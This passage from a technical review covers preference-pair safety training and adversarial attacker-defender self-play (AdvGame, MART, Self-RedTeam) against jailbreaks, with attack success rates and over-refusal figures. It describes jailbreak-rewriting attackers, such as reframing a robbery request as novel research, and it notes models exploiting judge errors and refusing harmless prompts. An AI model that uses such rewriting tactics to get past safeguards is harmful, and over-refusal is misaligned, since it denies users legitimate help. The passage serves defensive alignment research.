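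None of these controls helped much, but the test could easily have missed a modest benefit, because with 100 prompts an ASR of 0.51 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.41 and 0.61. The length control matched only the average lengths of the safe and harmful answers. The two answers in a pair could still differ in length, so length could still have been a cue in many pairs. Wang and colleagues also tested each control separately, so a model could have relied on relevance or formatting once length stopped being useful.

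### Was the rejected answer harmful?

In the Egida pairs, the chosen responses come from other models and the rejected ones come from the target model, as in the pairs that worked worst in *More is Less*. A linear classifier would probably separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones easily, yet training on these pairs reduced the attack success rate.

One possible reason is that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used an answer as the rejected response only if Llama Guard had labelled it unsafe, while Wang and colleagues used the target model's answer whether or not it was harmful. Wang's models had already trained on 50,000 safety examples and presumably refused some of the prompts. If a model refused 40% of them, 4,000 of its 10,000 pairs would train it away from its own refusals. Training on pairs of two refusals can make a model comply more often, as the experiments on likelihood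 displacement showed.

Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but comparing two rows of the table comes close. The dataset's original pairs and the pairs in the bottom row use the same human-preferred responses. Only the rejected response changes, from an answer that people had ranked lower to an unchecked answer from the target model. That change raised ASR in all six models, by 27 to 37 percentage points.

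It also made the two sides differ in authorship, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of checking for harm. A better test would pair GPT-4o's refusals only with answers that a judge had found unsafe. Wang and colleagues describe a related variant, in which GPT-4o and the target model both reply and a reward model then chooses the better and worse answer, but their full results don't include it.

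Other evidence suggests that safety training works better when each pair contains one safe and one unsafe answer. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe gave a much safer model. When both answers are unsafe, DPO makes one more likely relative to the other without teaching the model to refuse. However, removing the pairs of two safe answers also removed examples that taught the model which safe answer was more helpful.

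A harmful rejected answer doesn't guarantee a good result either. *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment (ALKALI)* (2025) used Claude to rewrite unsafe outputs into safe ones, then trained two models with DPO on the resulting pairs. ASR fell only from 67.4% to 63.8% for Llama-3 8B and from 65.1% to 61.7% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The paper attributes the small drops to safe and unsafe answers remaining mixed together in the models' internal representations. The result counts against the idea that checking the rejected answers is enough, though differences in training or test attacks could also explain why Egida did better.

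### Answers that warn and then help

Some harmful answers are much less obviously harmful than a complete robbery plan. For example, a model might warn that robbery is a serious crime and then describe some of the steps. Using these borderline responses as rejected examples could teach the model something that blatantly unsafe ones can't.

A blatant answer usually differs from a refusal from the first word. DPO can separate the two by changing the opening, which is where Zhao, Cai and colleagues found most of its effect. Suppose instead that the chosen and rejected responses begin with exactly the same warning, $o$. The chosen response then continues with a refusal, $c_w$, and the rejected one with partial help, $c_l$. The probabilities of the warning cancel, leaving

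$$h(y_w)-h(y_l)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c_w\mid x,o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c_w\mid x,o)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c_l\mid x,o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c_l\mid x,o)}.$$

The model can reduce this loss only by changing what it does after the warning, so it has to learn that a warning doesn't make the help that follows acceptable.

This lesson can help defend against attacks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that red-teamers got more harmful answers when they asked for disclaimers or trigger warnings over several turns and combined this with other attacks. The paper suggests that the warnings may have given the model a way to comply that overlapped with its safety training.

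If the chosen response is a flat refusal and only the rejected response contains a warning, DPO makes the warning less likely along with the harmful content. The model could then give fewer useful warnings in harmless answers, such as advice about medicines.

Because the two responses in a borderline pair are similar, the chosen one is more likely to lose probability along with the rejected one, even if their shared words cancel exactly. People and automatic judges are also more likely to disagree about which answers are harmful, as the split votes on Egida's answers suggest.

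Inconsistent labels limit how far DPO separates the answers. Suppose that judges rank similar pairs correctly with probability $a$. The average loss is

$$-a\log\sigma(\beta m)-(1-a)\log\sigma(-\beta m),$$

where $m$ is the gap between the log-ratios. This is lowest when $\sigma(\beta m)=a$. At $\beta=0.1$, the best gap is about 29 nats if the labels are 95% correct but only 8.5 nats if they are 70% correct. A model that memorises individual pairs can still push them further apart, but it would then be learning the judges' mistakes.

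Examples from Wang and colleagues show that borderline responses can be hard to score. When asked for a script to attack software, one model described in general terms what such a script would do, without writing one, and added that only trained, authorised professionals should use it. GPT-4o gave this answer a 5, the most harmful score. Another model refused, saying it lacked the necessary expertise, and received a 2, apparently because it hadn't objected to the request. A different judge could reasonably score the first answer lower, because it contains almost no practical help. Some of the high attack success rates in *More is Less* may therefore reflect models' willingness to go along with a request more than useful assistance.

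A borderline answer can also end up as the chosen response if the alternative is worse. Training would then make partial compliance more likely, as in the early datasets where the preferred reply was merely the less harmful of the two. *Patching LLM Like Software* avoids this by requiring the chosen response to fall below a fixed risk score, in addition to requiring a minimum gap in toxicity between the two responses.

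The best results came at moderate separability, which is consistent with borderline responses being useful but doesn't show that they caused the improvement. A moderately separable pair could also be two answers from the same model that share a writing style but differ clearly in harm.

### What Meta did for Llama 3

Meta's researchers included both adversarial and borderline examples in the DPO data for Llama 3. The borderline examples are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, not partly unsafe answers. One asks how to steal the spotlight from a friend. The researchers wanted the model to refuse the adversarial prompts and answer the borderline ones. They tested different proportions of adversarial, borderline and ordinary helpfulness examples to balance harmful answers against false refusals.

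The best mixture depended on model size. In supervised fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter ones to reach comparable safety. The larger models were also better at distinguishing adversarial prompts from borderline ones. The researchers also used different safety mixtures for different model sizes in DPO. A mixture that works for a large model may therefore leave a small one less safe or too ready to refuse.

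Meta found it "particularly effective" to make the two responses in a pair nearly orthogonal in an embedding space. An embedding represents a text as a vector, and two vectors are orthogonal when the cosine of the angle between them is zero. Similar texts usually have a cosine closer to 1, so this finding supports pairing very different answers. Meta gives no figures for the effect and doesn't specify which embedding it used.

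That doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that moderate separability works best. Orthogonality describes how the two answers in one pair relate, while linear separability describes whether one rule can sort the answers in a whole dataset, so either can occur without the other.

Suppose that the chosen and rejected answers to prompt $i$ have the embeddings $t_i+\delta u$ and $t_i-\delta u$. The unit vector $t_i$ represents the content they share, and $u$ is a unit vector at right angles to it that represents, say, a slight difference in formatting. The cosine between the answers is

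$$\frac{1-\delta^2}{1+\delta^2},$$

or 0.98 when $\delta$ is 0.1. The answers are nearly identical, but a classifier can separate every pair by looking only at $u$. In another dataset, the answers could be orthogonal in every pair but differ in an unrelated way each time. A linear rule that worked for some of those pairs would not carry over to new ones.

Safety data tends to have both properties, because refusals of different requests resemble one another. Meta's borderline prompts may help, because the helpful answer should be the chosen response and a refusal would be a natural rejected one. If half the pairs favour refusing and half favour helping, a classifier can't identify the chosen response without taking the user's request into account. The answers in each pair can then differ greatly without making refusal a reliable shortcut. This may reconcile the two findings, though neither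 group tested it.

### Pair rules in recent models

Some developers now have the model they are training write both answers, which removes most differences in style. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, sampled four answers to each prompt from the model they were about to train. On safety prompts, the best answer had to score above 3 out of 5 and at least 1 point higher than the worst, as judged by the open model gpt-oss-120b.

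On a whole-number scale, a minimum gap of 1 excludes only ties. A pair scored 5 and 4 qualifies, even though both answers may be safe. The rule therefore lets in borderline unsafe responses. The length-ratio limit of 1.5 is much stricter, so when the rejected response is detailed, the chosen one usually has to include an explanation.

Sampling also produces few clear contrasts when the model is already fairly safe. If the model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 5% of the time, four independent samples include both a safe and a harmful answer only about 19% of the time. If it gives a harmful answer 50% of the time, that rises to 88%.

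The developers of Index-1.9B, a small Chinese and English model, obtained the safe answer more directly. According to *Index SLM Technical Report*, they used a system prompt to make the fine-tuned model refuse and took that refusal as the chosen response. They preferred this to the human-written refusals that had made the model refuse too often.

This supports using the model's own writing, but the report gives no measurements for the comparison. The two refusals it prints, both to a request for how to create a computer virus, also differ in content. The human-written one only declines to answer and invites another question, while the model's explains the harm and suggests ways to protect a computer. The model's refusal may have worked better because it was more specific to the request, not only because the model wrote it.

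Stricter filtering can make up for a smaller dataset. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares DPO on filtered and unfiltered pairs, testing the models with an attack that discourages their usual refusals. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, training on 1,000 high-quality pairs reduced the attack success rate to 0.240, slightly below the 0.250 reached with 5,000 pairs from the full data. With 500 pairs, the rate was 0.288 for filtered data and 0.333 for unfiltered data. On Llama-3.1-8B, DPO also worked better with 5,406 filtered pairs than with the larger original set.

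### Choosing pairs that differ in different ways

A filter that examines one pair at a time can still select thousands of pairs that teach the same thing. Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, instead compare the differences within pairs across the whole dataset. They represent each pair by

$$z=e(x,y_w)-e(x,y_l),$$

where $e(x,y)$ is the average of the model's last-layer vectors over the tokens of a response. The vector $z$ points from the rejected response to the chosen one. Two pairs whose vectors point the same way probably push the model in a similar direction, so the second adds little.

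The researchers combined five public preference datasets with about 259,000 pairs in total, including 6,410 from Egida. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most, to extract 50 directions from the largest dataset. They then added directions from the other four datasets that these 50 did not cover. The main directions they identified included refusing to help with fraud, violent crime and manipulation, and giving constructive advice instead of encouraging retaliation.

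Each pair then gets a list of features, $\phi$, based on the squares of its coordinates along these directions. The method gives less weight to unusual values in the directions specific to one dataset, since these may be noise. The length of the feature vector, $q=\|\phi\|$, measures the strength of the difference between the two responses. For pairs $i$ and $j$, the method calculates

$$L_{ij}=q_iq_jK_{ij},\qquad K_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi_i-\phi_j\|^2}{2s^2}\right),$$

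where $s$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. It then builds up a subset one pair at a time, mainly choosing the pair that most increases the logarithm of the determinant of $L$ (with a tiny constant added for numerical stability).

For two pairs, the determinant is $q_1^2q_2^2(1-K_{12}^2)$. If their features are identical, $K_{12}$ is 1 and the determinant is zero, however strong the differences within each pair are. If $K_{12}$ is 0.9, the determinant is 19% of what it would be for two pairs with nothing in common. The method therefore favours strong differences but penalises repetition. An extra term, with a weight of 0.1, directly rewards strong differences.

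Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 30,000 selected pairs, or 11.6% of the full dataset. The average attack success rate (ASR) across four sets of attacks and harmful requests fell from 25.4% to 3.4%. It fell to 18.9% with 30,000 random pairs, 4.4% with 10,000 selected pairs, and 2.3% with the full dataset. On Gemma-3-1B, ASR was 22.8% after training on the 30,000 selected pairs and 25.6% after training on the full dataset.

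These results also limit what one can conclude from *More is Less*. ASR on Llama-3.2-3B fell sharply even though the answers came from public datasets rather than from the models being trained. Training on a model's own answers may help, but it isn't necessary for a large improvement.

Selecting for strength alone worked badly. In a test with 30,000 pairs, ignoring diversity raised ASR from 10.5% to 25.5% on the WildJailbreak prompts and from 2.9% to 21.4% against AutoDAN's automated search. The researchers attribute this to selecting many similar, easy pairs. A milder version, which balanced two measures of strength within each dataset, nearly matched the full method with 30,000 pairs but had about twice its ASR with 10,000. Large differences between answers seem useful as long as the pairs don't all differ in the same way.

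One weakness is that squaring the coordinates removes their signs. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses the direction of $z$ but doesn't change its features along the 50 main directions, so the method can't use those features to detect a reversed label. It might also treat a pair that teaches the model to answer a harmless request as a duplicate of one that teaches it to refuse a harmful request, so on a mixture like Meta's, it could discard the examples meant to prevent over-refusal.

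On the larger Llama-3.1-8B, where the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, careful selection mattered less. AutoDAN succeeded 81.7% of the time before training, 6.5% after training on random pairs and 0.2% (one success in 520 prompts) after training on selected pairs. On XSTest's unsafe prompts, the rate of harmful answers was 6.0% before training, 7.0% with random pairs and 5.2% with selected pairs. Selecting pairs with DEITA, which uses a language model to score the quality and complexity of examples, raised the rate to 31.5%, so pairs that look good by general standards can evidently make a model less safe.

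Zhang and colleagues also used XSTest's 250 safe prompts to measure over-refusal in the two smaller models, counting a partial refusal as half. For Llama-3.2-3B, the rate rose from 12.8% to 15.7% with selected pairs, compared with 16.0% for random pairs and 16.3% for the full dataset. For Gemma, it rose from 21.8% to 22.3% with selected pairs. The researchers describe this as lower than every other trained Gemma model, but their table lists lower rates for DEITA (18.6%) and selection by strength (20.6%). The increase for Llama amounts to about seven prompts, and the differences between most of the selection methods are smaller, so this test provides little evidence about which method best avoids over-refusal.

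## How does training against an attacker that keeps learning work?

Careful selection makes a preference dataset more useful, but the harmful answers stay the same while the model training on them changes. Several groups therefore train an opponent alongside the target model, usually an attacker that rewrites requests. As the target model (the defender) improves, new attacks and answers replace the old ones.

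### Why a fixed set goes stale

The rejected responses in a fixed dataset show what a model got wrong before training. After a few passes over the data, the model rarely writes anything like them. Once a pair's sigmoid weight is small, further training on it changes the model very little. The model might still give other kinds of harmful answers, but the dataset has no examples of those.

Newly sampled answers keep the weight higher. Suppose the current model writes two answers to a prompt and a judge ranks them. Both answers come from the same distribution, so either is equally likely to have the higher log-ratio. If the judge's ranking is unrelated to the log-ratios, the sigmoid weight averages exactly 0.5, however long training lasts. The average drops only as the model learns to favour the answers the judge prefers.

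Attack prompts also become less effective as the target model is trained. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested suffixes from GCG's automated search in *MART*, on a model that went through several rounds of safety training. The suffixes drew more harmful answers than any other attack in the first round, but worked less well once the model had trained on safe replies. The researchers suggest that a model can easily recognise ungrammatical text at the end of a request.

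The reward model can also become outdated. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) points out that after a few updates, a language model writes answers unlike those its reward model was trained on, so the reward model's scores become less reliable.

### Taking turns

MART (multi-round automatic red-teaming) trains the attacker and the target model in alternating rounds. Ge and colleagues at Meta started both from the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which they had fine-tuned on about 3,850 ordinary instructions. They also wrote about 2,400 attack prompts and used most of them to teach the attacker to turn one malicious prompt into another on the same topic and in the same style.

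In each round, the attacker writes variations on the prompts that worked in the previous round, and the target model answers them. Two reward models then score every answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe answers become training examples for the attacker. Answers that score well on both measures become training examples for the target model.

MART uses supervised fine-tuning on the target model's own best replies, with no rejected responses. It uses the unsafe answers only to identify which prompts worked. The helpfulness threshold also excludes many curt refusals. For example, when someone asked for an insulting tweet, the model called the premise a harmful stereotype and declined. That reply scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so it was left out of the training data.

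The table shows the percentage of answers that the safety reward model considered unsafe.

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks written by people | 31.4 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic's harmlessness test set | 26.7 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 10.2 |

In round 2, the attacker became slightly more successful even though the target model had become safer on the other two sets. Its success then fell, and by round 4 it needed about ten prompts to find one failure. The researchers stopped there because they could no longer collect enough training data. Using a learning attacker delayed but didn't prevent the shortage of failures that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues met with fixed attack styles.

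The fall from 31.4% to 4.8% also overstates the improvement, because the safety reward model that measured it had selected the training data. Human raters found that unsafe answers to the held-out attacks fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a reduction of about half rather than 85%.

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* uses a reward model as the opponent and does not change the prompts. GPT-4 first answers 20,000 queries from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. The reward model and the language model then take turns training. The reward model learns to score GPT-4's answers above the language model's current answers. The language model writes four answers to each of 66,000 other queries and learns from the reward model's scores through a method such as DPO. This keeps the reward model current with the language model's answers without anyone having to label new ones.

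When GPT-4's answers are paired with the model's own, the reward model can learn to tell them apart by style, the shortcut seen in *More is Less*. Adding a second loss term, on ordinary human preferences, seems to prevent this. The reward model trained with both terms agreed with people on 66.7% of test pairs, compared with 63.0% for one trained only on human preferences and 56.6% for one trained without the second term. After one round of DPO with the two-term reward model, the language model beat its starting version in 74.2% of comparisons, up from 68.9% with the ordinary reward model. These experiments didn't include jailbreaks, and many of the rejected answers may have been harmless.

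### Rewriting the prompt around a fixed pair

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, a different group from the one behind *More is Less*, keep both answers fixed and change only the prompt. For each pair in Anthropic's harmlessness data, the attacker writes eight versions of the prompt. Each version $x'$ gets the score

$$R(x')=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x')}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x')}-\alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x')}.$$

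The first term is high when the defender assigns a higher probability to the rejected answer than to the chosen one. The second subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of the same quantity under the reference model. The attacker trains with DPO to prefer the highest-scoring version of the prompt to the lowest-scoring one. The defender also trains with DPO, on the original two answers with the highest-scoring version as the prompt. The score comes from the defender's own probabilities, so no outside judge is needed.

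When $\alpha$ is 1, $R$ is the negative of the gap $m$ in the DPO loss, so the attacker learns to find the prompts where the defender's loss is highest. This is the standard method of adversarial training, but it worked worst here. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 65% of 60 prompts, compared with 83% when $\alpha$ was 0.2. Settings of 0.1 and 0.4 both scored 72%, seven prompts fewer than 0.2, so the advantage of 0.2 may be partly luck.

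Training the attacker made a large difference for Mistral-7B. On HarmBench's plain harmful requests, the model's ASR was 56.3% before training, 32.5% after ordinary DPO, 31.3% after training against a fixed attacker, and 11.3% after training against a learning attacker. Against GCG, ASR was 67.5% before training, 58.8% after ordinary DPO, 55.0% with the fixed attacker, and 41.3% with the learning attacker. Llama-3-8B already refused most plain requests, and its ASR on them fell only from 7.5% to 6.3%.

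The score $R$ compares the probabilities of two existing texts, so a prompt can score highly even if the defender would never write either one. The algorithm also doesn't check that a rewritten prompt still means the same thing as the original. If the attacker turned the robbery request into a request for a film scene, the rejected answer might be the better reply, and the defender would learn to avoid it.

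Wang and colleagues report that Mistral's refusal rate on XSTest rose from 20.0% to 40.9%, which they treat as an increase in false refusals on 250 harmless prompts. But the published rates, like those for DOOR, suggest that they tested all 450 prompts, including the 200 unsafe ones, so most of the increase could be correct refusals.

### One step of AdvGame

Paulus and colleagues developed AdvGame, in which prompts and answers both change and both models update at every step. The seed requests are plain harmful and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset that also contains jailbreak-style versions of both. The attacker and the judge know whether a seed is harmful, but the defender has to work it out from the rewritten request. Each step runs as follows:

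1. The attacker writes two rewrites of the seed.
2. A judge model checks whether each rewrite is faithful, meaning that it keeps the seed's intent.
3. The defender writes two answers to each faithful rewrite.
4. The judge compares the two answers to each rewrite. For a harmful seed, the better deflection wins, and for a harmless one, the more helpful answer wins.
5. The judge compares the two rewrites by looking at the winning answer to each. For a harmful seed, the rewrite with the more compliant answer wins. For a harmless seed, the one with the more evasive answer wins.
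6. A DPO update trains the defender on its pairs of answers, and another trains the attacker on its pair of rewrites.

One seed yields up to four answers, which form two pairs for the defender, and one pair for the attacker. The defender's loss is the ordinary DPO loss with the rewrite as the prompt. The attacker's loss has the same form, with rewrites in place of answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[g(x_w)-g(x_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad g(x)=\log\frac{\rho_\phi(x\mid c,s)}{\rho_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c,s)}$$

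Here $s$ is the seed, $c$ is its label (harmful or harmless), $\rho_\phi$ is the attacker and $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it. The frozen copy keeps the attacker's output close to ordinary, readable language. Step 5 uses the winning answers, so the attacker trains against a slightly better defender than the current one. Paulus and colleagues found that this helped a little.

Suppose the seed asks for a robbery plan, and the attacker rewrites it once as research for a novel and once as a security review. The defender's better answer to the novel version discusses how heist stories build tension, but its better answer to the security version includes some real steps. The security version therefore wins, and the attacker learns to write more like it. For each rewrite, the defender's worse answer becomes the rejected response.

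The worse answer in a pair need not be harmful. If the defender answers a rewrite harmfully 30% of the time, 42% of the answer pairs for that rewrite contain one safe answer and one harmful one. Once the rate falls to 5%, about 90% of pairs contain two safe answers. Late in training, the defender therefore learns mostly from differences between safe answers to harmful requests.

What the defender learns depends on the judge's scoring instructions. Under these instructions, the judge gives a plain refusal 3 to 5 out of 10 and a constructive redirection 8 to 10, because the redirection engages with the user and offers safe related information. An informative answer that leaks minor operational details gets 6 or 7, so a borderline unsafe response could become the chosen example and a plain refusal the rejected one.

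Pairs of two safe answers can also make a model more compliant, as in the experiments on likelihood displacement. Unlike a fixed dataset, AdvGame can correct both problems during training. If the defender starts to comply more, harmful answers reappear among its samples, and the judge can rank them below safe ones in the next steps.

### Why the attacker doesn't gain from every failure

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, for their system, Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues argue that a zero-sum game makes the attacker's task too easy. Gibberish is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer, so it counts as a failure for the defender on every seed. An attacker rewarded for every failure could learn to confuse the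 defender, which would teach the defender little about telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

AdvGame instead swaps the two goals, rewarding the attacker for getting compliance on a harmful seed and deflection on a harmless one. Gibberish earns little under either goal. The attacker does best when it makes a harmful request look harmless or a harmless one look harmful.

The faithfulness check closes another loophole. Without it, the attacker could turn the robbery request into a question about bank opening hours and get a compliant answer. The algorithm therefore always ranks a faithful rewrite above an unfaithful one, and skips the seed if neither is faithful. Liu and colleagues saw this loophole in practice when they trained an attacker against a fixed defender. The attacker kept succeeding, but its rewrites matched the intent of their seeds much less often.

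The argument about gibberish is plausible, but Paulus and colleagues didn't test a zero-sum version of AdvGame. The argument also applies less clearly to Self-RedTeam, which scores answers with separate labels for harm and refusal. A classifier would probably label gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal. If the prompt was harmless, the defender would then get the highest score, so the attacker would gain nothing by provoking gibberish.

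### Results

Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for up to 1,000 steps or 48 hours on 16 GPUs. The table's first four rows give ASR on fixed sets of jailbreak prompts, and the next three give it under adaptive attacks on HarmBench requests. TAP resembles PAIR but explores several branches of revised prompts. The last two rows give the percentage of harmless prompts that the model answered (higher is better).

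| Test | Qwen, original | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6 | 22.0 | 1.2 | 29.7 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
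| TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| Harmless WildJailbreak | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| Harmless XSTest | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |

The PAIR and TAP results are the most convincing, because these attacks adapt to the trained defender and weren't used to train it. WildJailbreak is an easier test for AdvGame because AdvGame's seeds come from the same dataset. GCG still succeeded about a quarter of the time. Its suffixes usually aren't readable, and the researchers had concentrated on attacks in readable language.

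On Llama, AdvGame barely reduced the attack success rate for DAN, the "Do Anything Now" prompts that people have circulated online. A defender learns only from the attacks its opponent finds, and the Llama attacker may never have found this style. The attacker had to be an abliterated Llama because the ordinary version refused to write attacks.

They also blame a weaker attacker for Llama's fall in compliance on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, from 98.8% to 69.9%. They think it produced too few harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, so the defender got too little training in answering them. Llama's ASR may therefore be lower partly because the model refuses more readily. General ability held up well, and Arena-Hard scores rose from 55.5 to 61.3 for Qwen and from 33.6 to 41.0 for Llama.

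The comparison with Lifelong Safety Alignment, a 2025 method, shows that ASR can be misleading on its own. That method also uses separate attacker and defender models but trains them in turns. Its Llama-3-8B defender had an ASR of 0.1% on WildJailbreak, compared with 6.4% for AdvGame's Llama-3.1 defender. However, the Lifelong Safety Alignment defender answered only 11.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts and scored 4.4 on Arena-Hard.

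Training also produces an attacker that developers can use to test other models. With ten attempts per request, AdvGame's attacker succeeded against the original Qwen model on 55.6% of HarmBench requests, a higher rate than PAIR or TAP but lower than GCG. The attacker uses ordinary text generation and needs no search, so it is convenient for testing but also an obvious candidate for misuse.

### Which parts of AdvGame matter?

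The next table gives ASR for Qwen after the researchers changed one part of AdvGame at a time.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Squared loss instead of the DPO loss | 4.7 | 7.8 | 13.0 |
| Attacker doesn't learn to attack | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No moving average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

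Training the attacker mattered less than the judge or the moving average. Without attacker training, the attack success rate roughly doubled on WildJailbreak but hardly changed on HarmBench. The untrained attacker still rewrote every seed, and the defender still produced new answers for the judge to compare. This may explain the contrast with Adversarial Preference Learning, where the answers never change and all new information must come from the prompts.

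Changing the judge made a bigger difference. The judge in the full method is given both answers at once, while the other version scores each answer separately and picks the one with the higher score. The separate scores rose during training and looked better than those from the full method, but the finished defender was less safe, and its Arena-Hard score fell from 61.3 to 56.3. Paulus and colleagues conclude that judging answers separately makes it easier for a model to exploit the judge's mistakes. A smaller judge produced a similar pattern of high scores during training.

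Averaging the players' weights mattered most. AdvGame keeps a second copy of each player, with weights that are a moving average over recent versions, so a single bad update hardly affects the copy. The averaged copies generate all the rewrites and answers, while DPO updates the current models. The researchers suggest that when the current models generate their own training data, they overfit to recent changes and training becomes unstable.

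The averaged copies are also the models that AdvGame returns at the end. Averaging can improve a model's weights regardless of how it affects the training data, so this comparison may reflect both benefits. Averaging also doesn't help with every training method. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses numerical scores, generating data from averaged copies raised ASR on WildJailbreak from 22.3% to 55.6%. GRPO works best on answers from the current model, while DPO can learn from answers that a slightly different model wrote.

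Changing the loss had little effect. The squared loss pulls the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target, whereas DPO always rewards a wider gap. On a fixed dataset, the choice of loss affects how soon a model stops learning from its pairs, but this may matter less when new pairs arrive at every step.

### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam uses a single model as both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. This saves memory, and any improvement in one role immediately changes the other. In each role, the model writes out reasoning that its opponent doesn't see.

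Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, the defender's answer to every prompt is safe according to the reward model. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always earns zero reward. If some prompt drew an answer with a negative reward, the attacker could keep the defender's average reward below zero by always using that prompt. But the defender could get back to zero by refusing, so this can't be an equilibrium.

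The theorem gives a reason for both players to keep learning, but it provides limited assurance about a real model. A defender that refuses everything also satisfies the safety condition, and the reward model may be wrong about what is safe. The training rewards also differ from those in the theorem, since they include bonuses to the attacker for faithful rewrites and to both players for correct formatting.

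Paulus and colleagues object to sharing weights between the attacker and defender. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted must be unsafe as a defender, and that a safe model may refuse to attack. The first claim seems too strong, because disguising a request for a robbery plan doesn't require writing the plan. Self-RedTeam also made the shared model safer in most tests. Its researchers standardised rewards separately for each role, which they found critical when one model has to learn from opposite rewards.

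Their experiments support training both sides. For Qwen2.5-14B, ASR on WildJailbreak was 74.2% before training, 50.5% after training the defender on fixed attacks, and 37.2% after self-play. Both trained versions also learned from the same ordinary instructions. The comparison doesn't show whether the attacker had to adapt or only had to supply new prompts. AdvGame's test with an untrained attacker does address that question. Self-play without the ordinary instructions took 44% to 48% longer than training the defender alone.

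An attacker facing a fixed defender also became repetitive. When GPT-4o sorted its attacks into 35 tactics, one tactic accounted for 86.3% of them. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, presumably because a tactic stops working once the defender learns to resist it. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024) addresses the problem of repetitive attacks by adding a reward for diverse prompts.

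Self-RedTeam's results for Llama differ between the two studies. Liu and colleagues report that their trained Llama-3.1-8B answered 93.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, but the version that Paulus and colleagues trained with the public code answered only 72.8%. The method appears sensitive to its settings, since the figure in the original study was only 52.8% without the private reasoning. The comparison with AdvGame may therefore understate how well Self-RedTeam can do on Llama. For Qwen, Paulus and colleagues used the weights that Liu and colleagues had released.

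### Training without rejected responses

Self-RedTeam trains on numerical rewards instead of preference pairs. A classifier labels whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal, and these labels determine the reward. The algorithm subtracts a penalty for drifting from the reference model and compares the result with the average for that role. Training makes answers more likely if they score above the average and less likely if they score below it. A harmful answer can still serve as a negative example, but it isn't paired with a chosen response.

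| Method | How the target model trains | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| MART | Fine-tuning on its own safe answers | None |
| *Adversarial Preference Optimization* with DPO | Its own answers, ranked by an updated reward model | Its lower-scoring answer |
| Adversarial Preference Learning | DPO on fixed answers to rewritten prompts | The dataset's less preferred answer |
| AdvGame | DPO on two new answers to each rewrite | Its own worse answer |
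| AdvGame with GRPO | Numerical scores | None |
| Self-RedTeam | Numerical rewards based on a classifier's labels | None |

The GRPO version of AdvGame gives the closest comparison between training on pairs and training on scores. On Qwen, its ASR was 14.9% on HarmBench and 22.3% on WildJailbreak, compared with 4.7% and 8.5% for the DPO version. On Llama, the GRPO version had a much lower ASR than the DPO version, at 1.5% on WildJailbreak, but it answered only 45.6% of the harmless prompts.

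The Qwen results seem to favour preference pairs, but the GRPO version also used a different kind of judge, one that scored each answer separately. When the DPO version used that kind of judge, its ASR was 14.1% on HarmBench and 30.8% on WildJailbreak, no better overall than GRPO's on these two tests. Much of AdvGame's advantage may therefore come from showing the judge both answers together rather than from the rejected response in the loss.

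## Do these pairs make models harder to attack?

Training a model to prefer refusals over its own harmful answers lowers the attack success rate (ASR) on jailbreaks that researchers wrote in advance, even in styles missing from the training data. It is less clear how well the trained model resists someone who adapts the attack to it, or how much of the improvement comes from the harmful answers rather than the refusals paired with them.

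### The Egida test

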